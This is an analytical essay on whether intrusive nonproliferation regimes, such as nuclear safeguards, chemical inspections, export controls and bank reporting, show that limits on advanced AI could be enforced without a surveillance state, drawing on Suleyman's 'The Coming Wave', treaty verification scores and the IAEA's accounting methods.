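# Intrusive nonproliferation regimes as precedents for controlling advanced AI without a surveillance state

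## Limits on advanced AI and the fear of a surveillance state

A nonproliferation regime is a set of treaties, laws and agencies meant to stop a dangerous capability from spreading. The best known deals with nuclear weapons, and similar arrangements cover toxic chemicals, exports with military uses and the movement of money. All of them depend on monitoring, with inspectors visiting factories, officials reading licence applications and bank staff looking through transactions. As AI systems have grown more capable, some researchers and company heads have called for limits on them too. Critics often object that nobody could enforce such limits without a surveillance state. A common reply is that governments already enforce limits on uranium and the ingredients of nerve agents, quite intrusively, in countries that remain free.

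Much of what these regimes monitor is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and the same AI chips can train a model that designs medicines or one that breaks into a hospital's computers. Those chips supply compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models, and most of it is in data centres. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware, even without the developer's consent.

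### Suleyman's dilemma

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division, expressed the worry about surveillance in a well-known 2023 book written with Bhaskar. *The Coming Wave* starts from the claim that, historically, almost every foundational technology has become cheaper and easier to use, and then spread. Suleyman and Bhaskar expect AI and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms) to do the same, which would put the means of mass harm within reach of small groups. Suleyman recalls a seminar on technology risks at which a professor described DNA synthesisers that cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a garage bench. The professor concluded that a single person today likely "has the capacity to kill a billion people."

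So openness risks catastrophe, but the other side of the dilemma is dystopia. Suleyman and Bhaskar expect some governments to anticipate the catastrophe and respond with "huge levels of surveillance along with massive intrusions into our private lives," justified by the need to prevent it. They call a balance of openness and closure that avoids both outcomes the narrow path, and they think the chance of staying on it shrinks as the technology gets cheaper and more powerful.

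They call for containment, which they define as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially even close down technologies. In the book's twelfth chapter, they write that controlling a technology ultimately means controlling "the people and societies behind it." Their remedy therefore involves surveillance from the start, and the open question is how much it needs. *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (Suleyman, 2023), an extract from the book, calls for containment strong enough to stop a runaway catastrophe "but not so invasively as to invite a dystopia." Suleyman does not claim to know how to do this. At the end of the first chapter, they concede that containment looks impossible but insist that it must be possible.

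The book closes with ten steps, several of which borrow from existing regimes. Mitcham and Fuchs (2024), reviewing the book in *AI's Wave*, list among them audits of safety measures, export controls to slow development, and "our generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty." Suleyman has also argued that governments should license powerful AI systems, as Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reported.

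Nuclear weapons are hard to reconcile with the claim that technologies inevitably spread. States have used them only twice, both times in 1945, and arsenals are well below their 1980s peak. According to Boston's summary, *The Coming Wave* counts them among the most contained technologies in history but still treats the containment problem as unsolved, because someone might steal or build a bomb. Suleyman (2024) gives more reasons in *Containment for AI*: thousands of warheads remain deployed, new states keep trying to build them, and accidents and near misses have been regular since the beginning. One of his examples is nuclear material that disappeared from a US government employee's car in 2017. He concludes that if nuclear weapons are an exception to technological spread, they are "at best a very partial and uneasy exception."

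The same history can look better when compared with what people expected at the time. In the 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973, with many others following as costs fell. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists the eight, including Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany. None of those four ever built one, and nine states have nuclear weapons today. This comparison doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to inspections and how much to alliances, expense or luck.

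Not everyone accepts that the dilemma is real. Worley, in a review of *The Coming Wave* for the US Air Force's university press, thinks Suleyman overstates the threat, neglects the possibility that societies will adapt gradually, and proposes "largely unattainable" steps. Mitcham and Fuchs also find many of the proposals naive and doubt that any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in another review of the book, take the threat seriously but think Suleyman relies too much on the nation-state. In their view, containment has to be international, and states would have to give up some sovereignty to achieve it. Others would focus on making society more resilient to AI's harms instead of controlling AI itself.

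### What a limit would require someone to watch

"Limits on advanced AI" could mean a cap on the size of training runs, conditions on releasing a model, security rules for model weights, or a pause, and these require very different amounts of monitoring.

A cap on training runs is the easiest limit to picture as a nuclear-style control, because it applies to something physical. The compute in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed actually achieved, times the length of the run. A data-centre chip of the kind common in 2024 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, reaching a hypothetical cap of $10^{26}$ operations in a hundred days would take about 29,000 chips. Enforcing such a cap requires knowing where large clusters of chips are,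 who controls them and roughly what they are doing. This means monitoring companies and buildings, which most people would never notice.

A cap would become harder to enforce as methods improved. If a developer could reach the same capability with a tenth of the operations, 2,900 chips would be enough, and a regulator who wanted to prevent the same danger would have to lower the cap and watch many more places. Tools under discussion for this sort of limit include chip tracking, training thresholds, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China. The podcast Clearer Thinking raises the question of whether they could delay the danger. There are also proposals for inspecting data centres without exposing their secrets.

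Securing model weights would require monitoring fewer people, but more closely. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Protecting it means vetting the staff and contractors who have access, logging what they open, and monitoring outgoing network traffic. No one outside the developer and its suppliers would need to be watched, at least until a copy gets out.

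Conditions on release could start with tests and audits that a developer has to pass before it offers a model to the public. If the company then runs the model on its own servers, it can see what customers ask for, refuse some requests and cut people off, so enforcement means monitoring users, somewhat as a bank monitors account holders. The company permanently loses this control if it publishes the weights. Suleyman has criticised open release for this reason, and said in 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* that he meant future generations of models, which could put "massively chaotic destabilising tools" in everybody's hands. A government could enforce a ban before publication by watching developers, but afterwards it would have to search private machines for copies, which is the kind of surveillance people fear.

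A pause is harder to classify because it could apply to large training runs or to research. A pause on large training runs is a cap set at or below the present level, so it would need the same checks, though the incentive to cheat would probably be greater. Ideas for better training methods come out of small experiments, papers and conversations, so enforcing a pause on research would mean watching what scientists do and perhaps what they tell each other. A guest commentator for the British defence think tank RUSI, who spent much of a career reducing nuclear risks, shares the alarm behind such proposals. The commentator warns that superintelligent AI, meaning systems vastly more capable than humans in every domain, would compromise national security and upend international stability, and argues that warnings from the scientists building it place a duty on political leaders. Suleyman and Bhaskar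 doubt that states or companies would give up so much commercial and strategic value, and they consider long technological stagnation dangerous in itself.

### What would count as dystopia

An extract from Suleyman's book, Scroll.in's *A new book shows how the Covid-19 pandemic exacerbated digital surveillance*, illustrates total surveillance with an ordinary day in a city like London, in which a watch records a heart rate, street cameras film a commute, office software tracks eye movements and a supermarket logs dinner. All of this data collection already happens. Suleyman writes that the remaining step is to join the databases into a single system, and he thinks China has gone furthest towards doing so. His evidence includes the "Sharp Eyes" programme, which aimed to cover all public space with facial recognition, and the police of Fujian Province, who estimated that they held 2.5 billion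 facial images.

A usable definition of "dystopia" for judging a control regime is continuous, suspicionless and unaccountable monitoring of ordinary people. Monitoring is continuous if it does not stop when a particular check is over. It is suspicionless if the watchers need no reason to think that the person has done anything wrong, and unaccountable if no court, legislature or independent body can find out what the watchers do and make them stop. Ordinary people are those with no special role in handling the dangerous material or technology.

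The definition requires all the conditions to hold at once. A camera in an enrichment plant runs continuously and requires no suspicion, but it films uranium and people who chose to work in a regulated industry. A wiretap on a suspect's phone reaches into private life, but in a country with working courts a judge has to approve it first. Bank monitoring comes much closer to meeting the definition because it runs all the time, covers almost everyone with an account and starts without suspicion, so whether it qualifies depends largely on whether anyone holds the watchers to account. Strict licensing of a dozen AI companies would not be dystopian in this sense, even if the companies strongly disliked it. The definition leaves out some real abuses, such as a government giving licences to its friends.

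### The argument from precedent

Most of the evidence comes from four existing regimes. Under nuclear safeguards, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit chemical plants, many of them private, to confirm that nobody is making weapons there. Export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending listed dual-use goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks and some other businesses to identify their customers and report suspicious ones to the state.

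Some writers on AI already reason from this history. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose strategy paper the Center for AI Safety promotes, build their proposals for superintelligent AI on deterrence and nonproliferation. The argument that such controls need not produce a surveillance state has six premises:

1. These regimes monitor intrusively.
2. They leave civil liberties largely intact.
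3. They work well enough to be worth having.
4. They won political acceptance.
5. Advanced AI is like the things they control in the ways that matter.
6. Controls on AI would stay within similar bounds.

The conclusion is that governments could enforce limits on advanced AI without a surveillance state. Premises 1 to 4 are claims about the past, and evidence about each regime can more or less settle them. Premises 5 and 6 are about AI, so someone could accept the first four and still reject the conclusion by rejecting premise 5 or 6.

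Premise 1 is the least controversial, and the argument needs it, since a regime that monitored hardly anyone would not be a precedent for one that has to monitor people. But it also makes premise 2 harder to defend, especially for banks. Premise 4 is true in that the regimes exist, but accepting them may have required little sacrifice in some cases. Suleyman points out that chemical weapons offer limited advantages and many drawbacks, while a lead in AI promises enormous military and economic gains, which makes it harder to refuse.

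Premise 3 is disputed even for the nuclear regime. Harvard's Belfer Center describes the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as under growing strain, with China and North Korea expanding their arsenals and Israel and the United States having used force against Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. A defender can answer that the treaty may have kept the number of nuclear states low for half a century even if it is now in trouble. The two sides often agree on the facts but disagree about how much failure is acceptable when the danger is this large.

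The sharpest disagreement is over premise 5. Suleyman proposes questions for judging how hard a technology is to contain, and AI does badly on most of them because computers have many purposes while a nuclear weapon has one, software spreads more easily than physical goods, and the price of computing keeps falling. But he also notes that advanced chips depend on rare and highly concentrated materials, machines and knowledge, which makes containment easier in the near term. Bill Gates is more pessimistic in *My favorite book on AI* (2024). He thinks that physical security and strict access controls could contain nuclear weapons, but that the development of AI and biotechnology is "nearly impossible to detect or monitor." That seems too strong for a training run that fills a building with tens of thousands of chips, though it is closer to the truth for a copied model that someone runs in private.

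Premise 6 is a prediction about what governments will do with a power once they have it, and what they will do when the first version of a control stops working. Cold War arms agreements offer some encouragement. The Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, notes that they were generally narrow, often covering a single type of weapon or delivery system, and that their strong verification allowed two hostile superpowers to trust that the other was complying. But a narrow rule is harder to write for a general-purpose model than for a missile. If the rule has to widen every time training gets cheaper, the limits that held for missiles or uranium may not hold for AI.

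## What makes a control regime intrusive

The first premise of the argument from precedent is that existing regimes monitor intrusively, but they do so in very different ways. Inspectors who X-ray missiles outside one factory are intrusive, and so is a law that makes banks report millions of cash transactions, but few people would object to both for the same reason. Monitoring is generally more intrusive the more it reveals about the watched party's affairs, especially those unrelated to the limit it enforces.

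Some of that exposure is unavoidable. Inspectors checking one weapon at a military base may see others, and inspectors at a chemical plant, who will normally find only lawful production, may learn trade secrets. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a United Nations handbook on verification (checking whether a party keeps to agreed limits), treats this exposure as a drawback that negotiators have to weigh against certainty about compliance. It describes a rule of reciprocity by which each side, though it wants to see as much of the other as possible, has to accept equally intrusive checks itself. Intrusive measures are also harder to negotiate and more expensive to run, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009).

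### Seven dimensions

The effect of monitoring on civil liberties depends heavily on whether the watched party is a state, a licensed firm or a private person. In *Surveillance Studies*, the sociologist Gary Marx (2015) distinguishes the privacy of individuals from the secrecy of organisations and argues that standards for organisations should not automatically apply to individuals. A state that opens a missile base gives up a military secret and a company that admits inspectors risks a commercial one, but neither has personal privacy to lose. Their employees do, so inspecting a company becomes surveillance of individuals once it involves vetting staff or reading their messages.

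Access ranges from studying satellite photographs and paper declarations to opening containers and entering any room. Under managed access, the host can cover equipment, switch off computers or keep inspectors to agreed areas. Instruments can replace inspectors, though UNIDIR warns that they sometimes reveal more than a person would see. The wording of the limit also matters, because a complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a cap. Finding a single banned item proves a violation, whereas a cap requires counting. This encouraged American and Soviet negotiators to ban all their intermediate-range missiles in 1987 instead of letting each side keep a few.

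Marx calls monitoring categorical when it covers everyone in a group without cause, and particularised when the watcher needs a reason to look at a given person. American bank reporting includes both. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports, counts 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions, which require no suspicion. That year, law enforcement agencies also sent 1,065 requests through FinCEN asking banks to search for 6,883 named subjects. These requests required reasonable suspicion of terrorism or money laundering.

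States often find suspicionless inspection more acceptable than inspection for cause, because everyone is treated the same and a visit implies no accusation. This is partly why the IAEA spends enormous resources checking countries that are unlikely ever to cheat. Private individuals, by contrast, usually want the state to have grounds before it looks into their affairs. Marx thinks reasonable people can favor either approach, since waiting for cause protects the innocent but also helps anyone who hides their preparations well.

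The watcher could be a rival state, an international body, the watched party's own government or a private company acting for it. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. The two parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral cases, while international bodies did the work nearly half the time in multilateral agreements. International bodies also handled nine of the 13 challenge mechanisms, which are used to dispute another party's compliance. This suggests that states prefer a neutral inspector when relations are bad. But neutral inspectors don't necessarily watch less. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) found that institutions use remote monitoring, such as always-on cameras, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each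 other.

The remaining dimensions are how long the watcher keeps records, what else it may use them for, and what the watched party can do about abuse. The OECD's *Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities* (2022) covers all three. The OECD's 38 member countries and the European Union declared that they seek such data only for specified, legitimate aims and never to suppress dissent, that they keep it only as long as the law authorises, and that more serious interference requires stricter approval. They also promised redress, which can include deletion or compensation. However, a government may withhold from people whether it looked at their data, which makes it hard for them to seek a remedy. The declaration describes what members say they already do, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of good behaviour.

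### Scoring the treaties

Researchers have tried to put a number on how thoroughly treaties verify compliance. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. They wanted to know whether states design stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. Their score combines six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms (weight 2.0)
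- the depth of access that inspectors get (2.0)
- whether inspections start automatically or the other side can delay or refuse them (1.5)
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover (1.5)
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties (a lower weight)
- provisions on "national technical means", which are a state's own satellites and other sensors (a lower weight)

The first four variables carry more than 70% of the total weight. The researchers chose these weights because the last two variables describe how the institutions are set up and don't directly verify anything. That is defensible, but a country that fears spying might care more about the inspectors' independence than about the number of mechanisms. The rankings change with the weights, which users can adjust in the online version, so small differences between treaties probably mean little.

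| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | US and Soviet long-range nuclear arms | 58.69 |
| New START (2010) | US and Russian long-range nuclear arms | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (1992) | Unarmed observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Ban on biological weapons | 18.82 |
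| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Ban on military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed | 13.82 |

High-risk treaties score 13.97 points more than low-risk ones on average, so verification does tend to be stronger where the danger is greater. But the gap between START I and the Seabed Treaty is more than three times as large. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons of mass destruction, yet it scores about half as much as an agreement on observation flights because its members never agreed on a verification protocol. Wan and colleagues conclude that political symmetry explains the top scores better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand rigorous checks from the other and had reason to, whereas multilateral negotiations produced weaker checks even on equally dangerous weapons.

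Symmetry is a plausible explanation, but the study doesn't establish it. It is not one of the six variables, and the researchers infer its role largely from outliers. The superpower treaties also covered some of the most dangerous weapons ever built, so it is hard to separate the effect of symmetry from that of danger in such a small sample. The Iran deal ranks fourth even though Iran negotiated it with several powers and was the only party that had to open its nuclear facilities, so pressure on a weaker party can apparently produce intensive verification too.

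A high score does not guarantee that an agreement will last. START I expired in 2009, the United States withdrew from both the INF Treaty and the Iran deal, and the attempt to renew New START failed. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and agreed inspection triggers to transfer most easily. They think deep access to systems or training data would be much harder to implement and justify, so even the most advanced models would probably face only selective oversight.

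The bigger problem with using the score to judge the risk of a surveillance state is that all six variables concern what states or inspectors may see of another state. None covers how many people are affected, how long anyone keeps their records or whether they can complain. *PROACTIVE Focus Area 4 Structured Decision Metrics Analysis* describes a rival method, VeriScore, which at least rates burden separately from assurance and security before combining the three. But a method designed for treaties will still miss most of what a domestic law does to citizens, as two very different cases show.

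### Votkinsk: deep access to one factory

The INF Treaty allowed the United States to station up to 30 inspectors outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, then a closed Soviet city. For up to thirteen years, they could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter around the clock, but they could not go inside. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the factory had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the permitted SS-25, which had a similar first stage and left in a similar canister. The second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. To tell the missiles apart, inspectors had the right to weigh and measure large railcars, scan the missiles inside, and have a canister opened eight times a year.

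The arrangements were reciprocal throughout. Soviet inspectors monitored a former missile-motor plant at Magna, Utah, where 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. At first they checked the larger loads with a tape measure and a measuring rod. At Votkinsk, Soviet escorts attended every measurement, and each side kept an original of the inspection reports, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes.

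The watched party could also push back. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to the American X-ray scanner, citing radiation safety, tape storage and the rules for joint operation. On 1 March the Americans asked to scan a railcar. The Soviets refused, and the railcar sat in a building in the American compound for more than a week. The Soviets then moved it out unscanned, though they let the inspectors look inside the canister. They also sent two more railcars through without scans. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries spent five days at the site and agreed on changes to the procedures, and the scanner was running by the end of March.

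Hardly any ordinary people noticed these measures, and the inspectors were the most closely confined. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined them in 1991, recalled in a letter published by the Federation of American Scientists that 30 people lived on about 2.5 acres. They had to request permission a full day before leaving, often didn't get it, and always went out under escort. In Utah, the Soviet inspectors spoke at local clubs and attended sports events under escort, but could not visit private homes.

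A later treaty, START I, kept the Americans at Votkinsk until December 2009 (The Washington Times, 2009), so the monitoring lasted more than 21 years. The Russians had left Utah over eight years earlier. On the Uppsala score, the INF Treaty is one of the most intensively verified agreements ever made, yet the monitoring at Votkinsk was far from dystopian in the sense defined earlier. It was continuous and required no suspicion, but it covered missiles instead of ordinary people, and a rival superpower could hold the monitors to account.

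### Bank reporting: shallow access to almost everyone

The US Bank Secrecy Act is close to the reverse. It requires banks, casinos and other businesses to report a customer's cash transactions totaling more than \$10,000 in a day, and any suspicious activity. No foreign inspector visits, and a cash report reveals much less about a customer than a search of their home would. But around 335,000 businesses and other filers send in these reports. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes much of the system, puts the total at more than 28.7 million in fiscal year 2025, or roughly 78,000 a day, most of them filed because of the size of a cash transaction rather than suspicion of a crime. Fewer people are named, since one customer can generate many reports, but banks have to monitor accounts in general to know which transactions to report.

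The reach of the cash rule has also grown without any new decision to extend it, because the Treasury set the \$10,000 threshold in 1972 and never raised it with inflation. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, calculated that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about \$72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

FinCEN gives 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies access to its tool for searching the filed reports. Users, including federal agencies that connect to the data directly, ran more than 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025. Tax investigators ran over 3.9 million of these, and other users work on drug cartels, fraud and terrorism. The controls on access have had serious gaps. According to FedScoop's *Treasury watchdog finds poor data practices in financial crimes unit*, the Treasury's inspector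 general found that users from 11 agencies had access without the required written agreements, and that one bank regulator had held bulk data for more than a decade without one. FinCEN cut off the regulator's bulk access in 2022 and accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. Such audits provide some oversight, but they do little for an individual customer, whom the bank is not allowed to tell about a suspicious activity report.

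### The four regimes compared

The regimes differ greatly in scale. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has around 100 inspectors. American banks and other businesses file more reports in an hour than the IAEA carries out checks in a year. Record-keeping varies least, since businesses must commonly keep records for at least five years, though governments can keep their copies longer. The regimes differ most in whom they watch and what that party can do about it.

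| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical inspections | Export controls | Know-your-customer rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is watched | States and nuclear operators | States and chemical firms | Exporters, researchers, foreign buyers | Almost everyone with an account |
| Depth of access | High at declared sites | High at selected plants | Medium: goods, buyers, end uses | Low: identity and transactions |
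| Suspicion needed | Not for routine visits | Only for challenge inspections | Not for licensing | Not for identity checks or cash reports |
| Who watches | IAEA inspectors | OPCW inspectors | National officials; firms screen buyers | Banks, for the state |
| Minimum record-keeping | Five years at the facility | Five years at US plants | Five years at US exporters | Five years at US banks |
| Other uses of the data | Few | Few | Sanctions, prosecutions | Tax, drugs, fraud, national security |
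| Remedy | Rejecting an inspector; diplomacy | Managed access; in the US, requiring a warrant | Appealing a refused licence | Weak, as reports are often secret |

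## How nuclear safeguards count material and look for what is undeclared

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA check all their nuclear material, as part of a bargain that also promises them access to civilian nuclear technology. Each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The agreement's purpose, as quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material." Diversion means taking material out of its declared, peaceful use. The IAEA defines both "timely" and "significant" numerically, and those numbers largely determine how often inspectors visit.

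### From declaration to conclusion

A state first gives the IAEA a declaration of what nuclear material it holds and where, along with the design of each facility that handles the material. Inspectors visit to confirm that the buildings match the designs. They must then judge whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what the state reported is true, and complete, meaning that the state left nothing out. Until the 1990s, they worked almost entirely on correctness.

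Checking correctness is mostly accounting. The IAEA divides a plant into areas and has the operator measure everything that enters or leaves each one. About once a year, the operator takes stock and calculates

$$\text{material unaccounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 300 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It receives 120 kg, ships 100 kg and counts 318.5 kg at the end. It should have 320 kg, so 1.5 kg is unaccounted for. The gap may be innocent, since uranium sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement is slightly off. Inspectors therefore compare it with the expected measurement error. If the standard error of the whole balance is 1 kg, an apparent loss of 1.5 kg or more would occur by chance about one year in fifteen, but a loss of 5 kg would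 need an explanation.

Material accounting works less well at plants that process large amounts of liquid or powder. The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, has a design capacity of around 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the yearly balance has a standard error of 1%, a common assumption for such plants, the error is 80 kg. Roughly 8 kg is enough for a bomb. Using the annual balance alone, and accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, inspectors would have a 95% chance of noticing a diversion only if it reached about 3.3 standard errors, which is 264 kg, or enough for 33 bombs. More frequent balances, cameras and seals help, but accounting alone can't rule out the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium from a plant that size.

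Inspectors also check the operator's figures for themselves. They weigh containers, use radiation detectors to estimate how enriched the uranium inside is, and send small samples to the IAEA's laboratories in Austria. They can learn a lot from checking only some of the containers. Imagine a store of 100 canisters that each hold 2.5 kg of uranium-235. Anyone who wants 25 kg has to empty ten of them. If inspectors open 20 at random, the chance that they find at least one empty canister is

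$$1 - \binom{90}{20} \Big/ \binom{100}{20} \approx 0.90$$

A more careful cheat might take a little from every canister, so inspectors measure a few of them very precisely as well.

Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and monitoring devices. If inspectors find the seal intact on a container they have already measured, they don't have to measure it again. The devices include cameras, radiation monitors and power monitors, which record a reactor's power output. Some equipment now transmits data remotely, including at power reactors in the United Arab Emirates, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

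Since the mid-1990s, inspectors have also wiped surfaces with cotton cloths and had laboratories check them for microscopic uranium particles. Enrichment plants shed these particles, which are very hard to clean up, and a single one can reveal how enriched the material was. In early 2023, samples from Iran's plant at Fordow included particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations in the process.

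Every year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state. For many states, it concludes only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For some, it concludes that all nuclear material did, which means it also found no sign of anything undeclared.

### Significant quantities and timely detection

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. The IAEA bases its goals for timely detection on how quickly a state could turn that material into weapon parts.

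| Material | One significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

For example, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% in June 2025. That contains about $440.9 \times 0.6 = 264.5$ kg of uranium-235, or around ten and a half significant quantities of 25 kg each. Iran also had 6,024.4 kg enriched up to 5%. This stock contains up to 301 kg of uranium-235, more than the 60% stock, but it amounts to only about four significant quantities because it would need much more enrichment to be used in a bomb.

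Some physicists consider the thresholds too high, since a skilled designer could build a bomb with less material. A well-prepared state might also need only a week or two to shape highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts, so inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still arrive too late. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes the goals as performance targets that determine how often and how intensively inspectors check. On that reading, the goals don't guarantee a warning.

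### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq accepted comprehensive safeguards in the 1970s. Inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and always found the declared material there. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the power to go almost anywhere, and they found a secret weapons programme with thousands of staff. It included enrichment with giant electromagnets, a method that the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned as inefficient. When inspectors tried to stop a convoy of lorries carrying some of this equipment away, Iraqi guards fired over their heads, but the inspectors still photographed the convoy.

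Part of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings where Iraq had declared no nuclear material, near the ones that inspectors visited. Routine inspections covered only agreed points where declared material was present, so the accounts could balance while a bomb programme continued nearby. The IAEA had the right to request special inspections elsewhere, but it had never done so to look for an undeclared site and had little information about where to look.

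Declared material was also at risk. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel. It hoped to have a bomb before anyone could respond, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA concluded from these discoveries, and from its experience in North Korea, that it also had to look for undeclared material and activities. Existing agreements allowed some of the new measures, such as taking environmental samples at declared sites. Others needed new legal authority, and in May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a Model Additional Protocol that states can add to their agreements.

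A state with an Additional Protocol has to declare much more. It lists its uranium mines, describes every building on its nuclear sites, and reports fuel research even when no nuclear material is involved. It also reports who makes centrifuge parts and other specialised equipment, and what it exports. A state hiding an enrichment plant would have to keep several false declarations consistent with one another, and with satellite photographs and foreign trade records.

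Inspectors can then ask for complementary access, a short visit to check that the declaration is complete or to resolve an inconsistency. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. The protocol bars them from using these visits to verify every declaration mechanically. The host can insist on managed access to protect commercial secrets, plant security or information that would help others build weapons, but it still has to help the inspectors answer their question another way.

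The IAEA decides how much checking each state needs by mapping the ways that state could get material for a bomb. According to its 2025 report on strengthening safeguards, staff estimate how long each route would take, classing two years or less as near term and five years or more as long term. They give more attention to shorter routes and more sensitive material. The IAEA bases its assessment on a state's technical abilities, the type of safeguards agreement it has and the conclusion the agency has drawn about it. After a recent revision of this method, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell for nearly all the states covered. This is modest evidence that wider disclosure can replace some physical intrusion.

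In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states, 137 of which had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 75 of those 137, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61 others it was still evaluating whether undeclared material might exist, which is not an accusation. For 2025, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) again reports 75 states with that conclusion, and 63 still under evaluation.

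Coverage is incomplete. The protocol is voluntary, and in mid-2025, 47 states with safeguards agreements had not brought it into force, including Brazil, which enriches uranium. Thirteen states with little or no nuclear material still had an outdated arrangement that suspends inspections, so the IAEA draws no conclusion about them.

### Who bears the intrusion

States and licensed operators bear nearly all of the burden of safeguards. A fuel factory must keep detailed records, stop work for stocktaking and accept cameras on site. The IAEA doesn't collect files on the general public, and people living near a German or Japanese reactor will probably never notice an inspection. Nuclear safeguards are clearly not dystopian by the definition used earlier.

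Safeguards are also much lighter on the countries that already have the bomb. The treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) accept them voluntarily, and the IAEA checks only selected facilities there. The American version of the Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, includes a national security exclusion that lets the United States refuse access to activities of "direct national security significance," and to any related places or information. The United States itself decides when the exclusion applies. Japan and Germany have no such exclusion and have to rely on managed access.

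The 2006 law that put the protocol into effect gives private American sites further protection. US officials accompany the inspectors and first ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses, the government needs an administrative warrant, in which a judge permits a regulatory inspection based on neutral standards instead of evidence of a crime. The judge considers, among other things, whether the protocol covers the place and whether the planned visit fits its purpose. The law also exempts information that firms supply under the protocol from freedom-of-information requests. International inspection can therefore coexist with constitutional limits on searches. But the United States is a weak test of whether a powerful country will tolerate intrusive checks, because it can keep inspectors away from the places where they would matter most.

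### North Korea: caught early

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single run in 1990. Inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, and laboratories dated them by measuring americium. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the proportion of americium shows when North Korea separated the plutonium. The samples pointed to several runs in different years, so North Korea might have had much more plutonium than it had declared.

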